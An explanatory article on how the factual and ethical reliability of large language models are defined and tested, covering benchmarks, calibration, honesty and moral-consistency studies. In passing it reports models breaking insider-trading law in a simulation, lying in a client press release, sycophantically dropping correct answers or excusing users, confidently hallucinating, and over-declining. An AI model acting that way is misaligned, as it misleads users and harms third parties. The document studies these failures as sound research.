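# Factual Reliability and Ethical Reliability in Large Language Models

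## What factual and ethical reliability mean, and why neither implies the other

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them factual questions, such as how much paracetamol a ten-kilo child may take, and ethical ones, such as whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. The assistants can give wrong answers to both kinds of question.

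A model is factually reliable to the degree that its answers to empirical questions are correct, don't change when someone rewords the question or pushes back, and are given with appropriate confidence. It is ethically reliable to the degree that its moral verdicts and conduct stay the same when nothing morally relevant has changed, and are acceptable by some stated standard. Stating the standard matters because people disagree about it in a way that they don't disagree about the capital of Australia.

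Neither the definitions of factual and ethical reliability nor the way developers make these models guarantees that a model with one kind of reliability will have the other. Testers therefore can't rely on checking a model's facts, which is fairly easy, to learn how far to trust its moral advice.

### How training shapes the answers

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the program processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. The resulting model imitates written language very well, including writing that is false or nasty. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people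 compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

Neither pretraining nor post-training aims directly at truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none, at least for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports from earlier work that post-training with human feedback improved truthfulness on several tests, but adds that a reward model is an imperfect proxy for truth and can reward answers that merely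 sound plausible. Moral advice presumably has a similar problem, since a rater may well prefer an answer that excuses the asker.

The same mechanism explains why answers vary with wording. A model computes its probabilities from all the text so far, so any change of wording changes the input. The model has to learn from training which changes matter, and it learns this imperfectly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that moral answers were highly sensitive to a change as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

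Chance also affects what a model writes, because the program normally draws each next fragment at random, in line with the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put seven models into a simulated job with an opportunity for illegal insider trading and varied only the temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature, so this variation is common but not universal.

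### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key. Consistency is giving the same answer to questions that are the same in substance, whether or not the answer is right. Testers often report inconsistency as a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a rewording, a reframing or social pressure.

Two small trials by Kalai and colleagues from May 2025 illustrate the difference between accuracy and consistency. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which are inconsistent and all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" every time, although the correct number is one. If it had answered "2" all ten times, it would have been perfectly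 consistent but never accurate.

Factual and moral questions differ in whether good answers guarantee consistency. If a question has a single correct answer, a model that gets it right under every wording is also consistent. But many moral questions seem to have two defensible answers, so a model can give an acceptable answer each time and still be at fault for contradicting itself from one day to the next.

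Testing for consistency also requires deciding which changes leave the question the same. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives two examples in its description of a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May, Google DeepMind scientists and other academics. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, though usually not when planning a surprise party, and deceit is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A model's verdict should therefore depend on whether there is a party but not on the day of the week. Anyone who writes such a test has already made a moral judgment, if a modest one, about which details matter.

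Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give the example of a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A model that knows little can still be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low. Kalai and colleagues blame bad calibration partly on how developers grade models. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing has the higher expected score. Calibration is hard to apply to ethics because checking whether a model's 70%-confident moral verdicts are right 70% of the time requires knowing which verdicts are right.

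### Honesty, truthfulness and sycophancy

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes. Judging whether a model is honest therefore requires a definition of what it believes, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) bases one on the model's behaviour. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a neutral question, with no pressure to lie, as long as its answers to related questions agree with it. If they don't agree, the model counts as having no belief on the matter. The model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept that statement.

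The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally, but puts the rate below 5% in a press release for a client, is accurate but dishonest. A model that puts the rate at 9% in every setting is inaccurate but honest. Both failures concern the same statistic, but the first is a failure of conduct. An honesty score therefore belongs under ethical reliability, even though, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues complain, developers often present truthfulness tests as if they measured honesty.

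*BeHonest (2024)* draws the boundary differently. It counts consistency as one of three parts of honesty, along with self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness, but concedes that inconsistency may come from the way models generate text and involve no dishonesty. That seems a good reason to keep consistency separate from honesty, since a model whose answers vary by chance would otherwise be marked down for dishonesty.

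Sycophancy means sacrificing truth or independent judgment to give users the answer they seem to want. It affects both factual and ethical reliability. A sycophantic model abandons a correct date when the user types "are you sure?", and it assures a user who has plainly treated his sister badly that he did nothing wrong.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Moral knowledge is the ability to say which acts people commonly judge right or wrong. Moral propensity is what a model tends to do or recommend when it isn't being tested on moral norms. A model may answer in a multiple-choice test that overcharging a confused pensioner is wrong, then overcharge one for an upgrade when it runs a support desk. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and hold that current models are far better at understanding them.

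Researchers disagree even about how well models understand moral questions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles" and divide it into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. Although the definition mentions acting, all five skills concern judgment. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a more favorable assessment. When leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, the schemes covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones. This result doesn't show how the models would act in practice, at a support desk for example.

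On this definition, moral knowledge is a kind of factual knowledge. It is an empirical fact that most people condemn stealing from a friend, and a model learns this from text much as it learns the boiling point of water. We would therefore expect moral knowledge to improve along with the rest of a model's knowledge. Propensity is not linked to factual knowledge by definition in this way.

### Four possible profiles

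Suppose a man selling a used car with worn brakes asks a model several times, in different words, how serious the fault is and whether he must tell the buyer.

| | Ethically reliable | Ethically unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Factually reliable** | Explains each time that worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, and each time tells him to disclose the fault. | Explains the fault correctly each time, but tells him to disclose it under one wording and to keep quiet under another. |
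| **Factually unreliable** | Calls the fault cosmetic or dangerous depending on the wording, but always tells him to pass on what he knows about the car. | Wavers about the brakes and about disclosure alike. |

A steady model doesn't necessarily belong in the top left cell. A model that called the brakes fine and recommended silence under every wording would have a flip rate of zero in both domains. It would still be wrong about the brakes, and anyone who thinks the buyer should be told about them would consider its ethical advice wrong too. Whether real models fall in all four cells or mostly along the diagonal has to be tested.

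### Factual premises and value premises

Factual and ethical reliability are still connected, because a practical moral verdict (one that tells somebody what to do) rests on both factual and value premises. An error in either can make the verdict wrong. "Give the baby this" depends on the factual premise that the stuff is safe and does some good, and on the value premise that one should give a baby what is good for it and keep harmful things away.

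Honey can carry spores of the bacterium that causes botulism, a dangerous form of paralysis, and the gut of a baby under one year old cannot yet reliably stop those spores from growing. Doctors therefore tell parents not to give honey before the first birthday. Suppose a model has the false belief that honey is safe at any age. A mother asks what might soothe her six-month-old's cough, and the model recommends a spoonful of honey because it will ease the throat and help the child sleep. The advice is bad and could put the child in hospital, but the values behind it are sound. Every reason in the answer concerns the child's good, and the same concern combined with the correct fact would lead to the correct advice.

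When asked neutrally, a second model correctly answers that honey is dangerous for infants. It still recommends honey to a mother because she mentions that she has already bought a jar and hopes to use it. Its advice is word for word the same as the first model's, so an evaluator who records only the recommendation will give both the same mark, although the first model's error comes from a missing fact and the second's from its priorities.

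A tester can help distinguish a factual fault from an ethical one by stating the correct fact in the prompt and asking again. If the model now gives the right verdict, the fault probably lay in the factual premise. If it still recommends honey, its values become more suspect, though it may also have overlooked the added sentence or failed to draw the inference. A right verdict isn't conclusive either. A warning about honey in the prompt is a fairly strong hint about the answer the user expects, so a merely sycophantic model could pass. The tester can weaken the hint by placing the fact among several others, or by having the user openly hope for the answer that the fact rules out.

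Libert and colleagues ran a test close to this diagnostic on nine models. In one scenario, the model works for a financial service that instructs it to favour linking to the online privacy policy, while a customer clearly wants a direct answer. In one variant, the legal department reports errors in the internal documents, so that only the online policy is correct, and the customer is happy to read it there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on giving the specific details, although the new facts meant that this openness no longer helped the customer. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, choosing erratically while the dilemma was open but correctly once added information had settled it. The ability to take new facts into account is evidently different from the ability to give consistent verdicts.

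Some researchers already use the distinction between the two kinds of premise. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 33 analyse errors in some form, and several of the 33 separate misreadings of a scenario's facts from misapplied principles.

### The missing answer key

The two kinds of reliability are hard to compare mainly because factual questions usually have an answer key, while many moral questions have none that everyone accepts. Snoswell and colleagues base this argument on what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the condition in which reasonable people can reasonably disagree. They think a moral "ground truth" is unattainable outside extreme cases. Polling doesn't solve the problem, because different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent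 even if each person's are consistent. Still, 52 of the 69 papers in the survey (75%) compare models with some reference answer, whether from crowd-workers or experts, while 28 (41%) test consistency and only 10 (15%) check whether a verdict falls within the range of the reasonable.

What should count as ethical reliability, then, depends partly on a view about what morality is.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, ethical reliability, like factual reliability, means giving correct verdicts consistently and with appropriate confidence. The realist sees the lack of an answer key as a gap in human knowledge, like an unsolved problem in mathematics. Agreement with a survey is only evidence of correctness, since in many times and places most people surveyed would have approved of slavery. The realist can test models on cases where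 the answer seems beyond serious doubt. On contested cases, two realists with different theories will score the same model differently, and no accepted measurement will settle which of them is right.

A relativist holds that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. There are then many sets of correct answers, and surveys are a sensible way to obtain them. A reliable model gives the verdict that fits the relevant community, and does so consistently within that community. If it answers a question about caring for elderly parents differently for users in two countries, the relativist considers this correct, though a realist may consider it inconsistent. The relativist has difficulty deciding which community a given user belongs to, and must also accept that a model that faithfully applies a cruel norm is fully reliable.

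Someone who tests a model only for coherence is trying to evaluate it without an answer key. Libert and colleagues propose four conditions for this. In what follows, $p$ is the share of runs in which a model chooses a certain action.

- Stability: $p$ should not depend on which paraphrase of the scenario the model receives.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise step by step, $p$ may stay level or move in one direction, but it should not swing back and forth. The score is the net change in $p$ divided by its total movement, after a correction for chance.
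- Decisiveness: $p$ should be close to 0 or 1. The score is one minus four times the average of $p(1-p)$, which gives zero for a coin flip.
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model should choose it. With $c$ as the share of such cases it gets right, the score is $2c-1$.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the employer's instruction to withhold them in 85–90% of runs. They scored 0.81 and 0.80, respectively. If that dilemma had a single correct answer, one of the two models would be reliably wrong, and the scores would not show it.

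That is the obvious objection to treating coherence as a whole account of ethical reliability, and Libert and colleagues largely accept it. They call their conditions a floor that any moral standard needs, and they don't specify the standard itself. Even these conditions are hard to meet. None of the nine models met all four in all three scenarios, and paraphrasing alone moved the share of runs with a given verdict by as much as 99 percentage points. But three scenarios are few, and the researchers point out that the easiest way for a model to score well is to have one firm preference.

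Snoswell and colleagues take a position in between. They ask for a "reasonable agent", whose verdicts stay within an acceptable range, come with adequate reasons and are consistent across similar cases, and whose mistakes are understandable. This standard rules out a consistently unethical agent without settling every dilemma, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends.

If researchers score a model's factual answers for correctness and its moral answers for steadiness, the two scores may diverge just because they measure different things. Researchers should compare factual steadiness with moral steadiness, and factual correctness with its nearest moral equivalent.

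### Reading a correlation

Researchers who score many models in both domains usually report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1 (or −100% to +100%). A value near +1 means that models scoring higher on one test also tend to score higher on the other, a value near −1 means they tend to score lower on the other, and a value near zero means there is neither tendency. Ren, Basart and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low and, for comparison, cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

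A correlation calculated from only a few models is imprecise. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.6 across ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.9. The uncertainty is greater still when models come from the same developer, because they tend to share training text and tuning methods and so are not independent observations. The 27 models that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues used for their correlations came from five families (GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek), so a pattern specific to five developers could be mistaken for a general one. Even a solid correlation may come from a third factor, such as model size, that raises both scores without either kind of reliability helping the other.

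## How factual reliability is tested

A model's factual score depends heavily on whether the test measures accuracy, consistency or calibration, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Accuracy against a key

The best-known accuracy test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school physics to professional law. A typical question might ask which vitamin prevents scurvy and offer vitamins A, C, D and K as the choices. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key, so random guessing gets about 25%. Leading models have scored around 90% since 2024, and the test no longer separates them well.

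Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA (2021) from 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. One example is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people have written that you will get arthritis, so a model that imitates human writing well may repeat the claim, although the evidence doesn't support it. In the main version of the test, the model writes a short answer, and graders mark it truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore counts as truthful, so graders also mark whether an answer is informative. In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These scores are out of date, but they were early evidence that models don't always become more factually reliable as they get better at imitating text.

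### The price of a wrong guess

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that MMLU and three other popular tests give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading rewards guessing.

Newer tests require short answers and score refusals differently from mistakes. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They chose questions that had a single indisputable answer and were hard for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each answered less than 40% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly, and that models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

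*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor from the testing company Artificial Analysis that has an explicit penalty. The original edition had 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. One question, reprinted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The model has to answer from memory, without a search tool. It is told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong.

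A model's net score is $100(c-w)$, where $c$ is the share of questions it gets right and $w$ the share it gets wrong. Refusals and partial answers count as zero. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong and declining otherwise.

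Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, $w/(1-c)$, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the model's answers are false. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate isn't impressive on its own. In early September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* table was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly everything it didn't know.

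### Consistency under rewording and negation

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduces ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as "capital of", which links Tirana to Albania. The model fills in the blank in sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The capital of Albania is ___" and "Albania's capital city is ___", and the researchers check whether it uses the same word in both.

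The usual consistency score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Suppose a model correctly answers "Tirana" to three wordings of a question and "Durrës" to a fourth. The answers agree in three of the six pairs, so its consistency is 50%, although its accuracy is 75%. Its flip rate is 50% if researchers count the pairs that disagree, but 25% if they count the answers that differ from the most common one, so flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the researchers counted the same way.

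Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, though it varied a lot from one relation to another. Those models predate chat assistants, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still in use. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (2023), which offers a corrected version of ParaRel, explains why ParaRel scores consistency only for relations with a single correct answer. "Switzerland shares a border with ___" has several correct answers, so a model that says France the first time and Italy the second has made no mistake.

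A model may also state a fact correctly when asked about it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) presents a test for this in which a model answers five short questions one at a time, then one long question that combines all five. A second model marks both sets of answers against an answer key, and the researchers compare the marks. The test is closer to ordinary use than filling in blanks, since people often ask an assistant for several facts at once.

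Negation tests check whether a model changes its answer when a statement is negated, as it should. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found in 2020 that the models of the time often completed "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, "fly". A paraphrase test would miss this failure, because a model that ignores the word "not" can still answer consistently when a question is reworded. Negation can also be used to test a model's confidence. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, it should give the claim's denial a 20% chance.

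### Calibration error

To test calibration, researchers need a confidence figure for each answer. They can ask the model to state a percentage, read off the probability that the model assigned to its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. They then sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The standard summary is the expected calibration error:

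$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of groups, $n_b$ the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ the total number of answers, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of the group's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ the group's average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Its calibration error is

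$$0.6\times|0.75-0.90|+0.4\times|0.60-0.60|=0.09.$$

Its confidence is off by nine percentage points on average, entirely because it is too sure of the answers it rates at 90%.

This model gets 69 of the 100 questions right. It could reduce its calibration error to zero by giving every answer 69% confidence, but its confidence would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that knows little can also be well calibrated, so calibration error is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

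Tests that penalize wrong answers give a coarse measure of a model's confidence, because declining a question shows only that its confidence is below some threshold.

### Equal knowledge, unequal guessing

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions about entities from a large database of facts. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, differed almost only in how readily they guessed. Both gave answers that fitted the entity 38.8% of the time, but Gemma answered wrongly on 58.7% of the questions and Llama on 30.0%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

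The same contrast appears among the strongest models. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of its answers right. Its net score is 22 points lower than its accuracy, which means 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong.

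| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The Carbon row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

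Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is more factually reliable depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon scores 59. With a three-point penalty, which might suit questions about drug doses, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 scores 2. Their scores are equal when the penalty is roughly half a point. Choosing the penalty is a value judgment about errors, even in a test that contains only factual questions.

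### Frontier models in 2026

Leading models know much more than they did a year ago. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, the best model in the paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 33, and by early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The current edition is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy, so Carbon's 54 is a bigger advance over those scores than the difference in points. According to Artificial Analysis, the current edition has 3,000 questions and each model answers them once, so small gaps, such as the two points between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, could well be chance.

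Models have improved much less steadily at admitting ignorance. On the older edition, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Hallucination rates rose in Anthropic's models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points in net score over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), which left the net score unchanged. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, despite an instruction in the prompt that declining was better than being wrong.

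Hallucination rates don't move in the same direction from one model generation to the next, which suggests that how often models admit ignorance depends not only on what they know but also a good deal on how developers train them to handle uncertainty. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current edition, at 4%. It isn't among the top three for net score, which, with so few wrong answers, implies that it gets fewer than half the questions right. In KGHaluBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions, and such excessive caution would make them rather frustrating to use.

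These figures are for models working from memory, but many assistants can now search the web. HalluHard, a test from Swiss and German researchers, covers both cases. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and adds two follow-up questions to each. Claude Opus 4.5, then among the leading models, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source doesn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a user who checks only that the source exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

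Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable, because some tasks are much harder than others. Recalling an obscure date, for example, is much harder than copying facts from a page. The company Vectara tests the easier kind of task. Models summarise a news article they are given, and the rate is the share of summaries with information that isn't in the article. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* listed rates between 0.8% and 4.9% for well-known models in August 2025.

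### What the tests miss

A model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Its score then reflects memorised answers and overstates its knowledge of the subject. MMLU's questions, for example, have been online since 2020. Artificial Analysis checks for contamination in its test by publishing some questions and keeping others private. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence that publication hasn't inflated scores on the test so far.

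Answer keys can also be wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an unclear question. In virology the figure was 57%. A model could get a perfect score only by reproducing these errors, and differences between models that score above 90% may partly reflect which errors they share with the key. In AA-Omniscience, a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, so any misreading of a source became part of the key.

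Answers are harder to grade when experts disagree about the facts, such as how many civilians a war killed or whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. SimpleQA includes only questions with one indisputable answer, which makes grading easy but leaves out many of the questions on which people most need a reliable source. A tester who wants to include disputed questions must choose between following the majority of experts, accepting any answer within a reasonable range, and grading only whether the model reports the disagreement fairly. Someone writing a moral test has much the same options, though better evidence might at least settle the minimum wage question one day.

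MMLU tests both factual and moral knowledge. About 900 of its questions describe two short scenarios and ask in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. The questions specify ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020, which makes the answer an empirical matter of what Americans thought. A model's MMLU score therefore partly measures moral knowledge, and some of any correlation between MMLU and a test of moral norms comes from this overlap in content.

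## How ethical reliability is tested

Researchers test ethical reliability by asking a model which acts people consider wrong, having it choose between actions in a dilemma, checking whether its verdict stays the same after an irrelevant change, or putting it in a simulated situation and recording what it does. A high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Published rates of conflicting verdicts after irrelevant changes range from zero to 78%, and much of that spread comes from differences in study design.

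### Moral knowledge against an answer key

ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is the best-known test of moral knowledge. It has about 130,000 short items on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, and crowd workers supplied the labels. A commonsense item might read: "I promised to feed my neighbour's cat while she was away, then went to the beach for the week." The model must decide whether the act is clearly wrong. On a justice item, it might have to judge whether an excuse is reasonable, for example: "I usually drive my assistant home, but I didn't today because her coat was blue." The score is the share of answers that match the labels.

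MMLU's questions on moral scenarios come from the same material. Like them, ETHICS tests moral knowledge and doesn't show how a model would behave.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, report two further objections to tests of this type. The first is that short items with a single right label let models exploit surface cues. For example, a program that marked every sentence containing "stole" as wrong would probably be right about most of them. The second is that sorting acts into right and wrong leaves out the weighing of competing considerations, a large part of moral judgment, and hides reasonable disagreement about the result.

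### Choices in clear and ambiguous dilemmas

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues asked 28 models available in 2023 to choose between two actions. Their test, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. In each clear scenario, one action breaks a common moral rule, and at least two of the three annotators agreed that the other action was clearly better. The ambiguous scenarios pair two unattractive actions and have no answer key.

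The researchers asked each question in six forms, combining three templates with both orders of the two actions. They sampled several answers to each form and calculated how often the model chose each action.

A model that chooses the white lie half the time overall may be undecided under every wording, or it may always lie under some wordings and never under others. A consistency score separates these cases:

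$$C=1-\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\text{KL}\bigl(p_z\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)$$

Here $Z$ is the set of question forms, $p_z$ gives the probabilities of the two actions under form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_z$ over all forms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose three forms always produce the lie and three never do. The average is then 50%, every form is as far from it as possible, and $C$ is 0 (with logarithms to base 2). If all six forms produce the lie half the time, every form matches the average and $C$ is 1, even though the model is equally likely to choose either action each time it answers. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report the model's uncertainty within each form separately.

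Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. A few were uncertain even in clear scenarios, some of them because their answers changed with the wording. Some models had definite preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4 and its main commercial rivals agreed with one another especially often. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between clear and ambiguous cases matters for the rest of this discussion.

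Whether a model should be uncertain about a white lie depends on the standard. Libert and colleagues' decisiveness condition, described earlier, would count the uncertainty as a fault. Someone who thinks telling the lie and not telling it are both defensible might consider the uncertainty appropriate, provided the model tells the user it is undecided and doesn't pick one at random.

### Changing the story

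MoralChoice averages over several question forms because a single form can give misleading results. Oh and Demberg experimented with relabelling the options and concluded that earlier claims about the moral preferences of language models could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had distorted the results.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is a much larger study of irrelevant changes. It uses 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In one, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey. He asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) had to decide whether the narrator, the other person, both or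 neither was at fault, or decline to give a verdict.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each story in 11 ways, which led to 129,156 further judgments. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts. These changes removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added one, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season". Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%, an average of two kinds of rewrite. One retold the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. The other still flipped 21.3%, though it kept the first person and only removed the forum's language, changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

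So most of the effect doesn't require a change of narrator. Perhaps the forum's jargon leads models to imitate the forum's habits, and they judge differently without it. The story may also not be the only thing that changed, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical across conditions in one place and as tailored to each format in another. They also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change what a reader infers about people's intentions or how close they are, which may be morally relevant.

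Some verdicts would have changed even if the stories had stayed the same, because models answer partly at random. To measure this, the researchers ran every original story three times. At least one verdict differed in 3.9% of stories for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. The researchers call this range the noise floor and conclude that the effect of surface changes falls largely within it.

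That comparison makes the models look more reliable than they are. A flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of the original three. By a rough calculation, chance alone produces a flip between a third and two thirds as often as it produces some disagreement among three verdicts. For GPT-4.1, chance would then flip the verdict in about 1% to 3% of stories. Surface changes flipped it in 7.3%, so details such as a remark about the weather do seem to change the verdict occasionally.

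The other six rewrites added a cue about blame, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. These flips aren't clearly errors, since a pattern of bad behaviour is evidence about who is at fault. The results also don't fit a simple account of sycophancy, which would predict that models side with the narrator. When the man in the tea story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and no longer asked for a judgment, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all stories, such self-defence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

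### Changing the instructions

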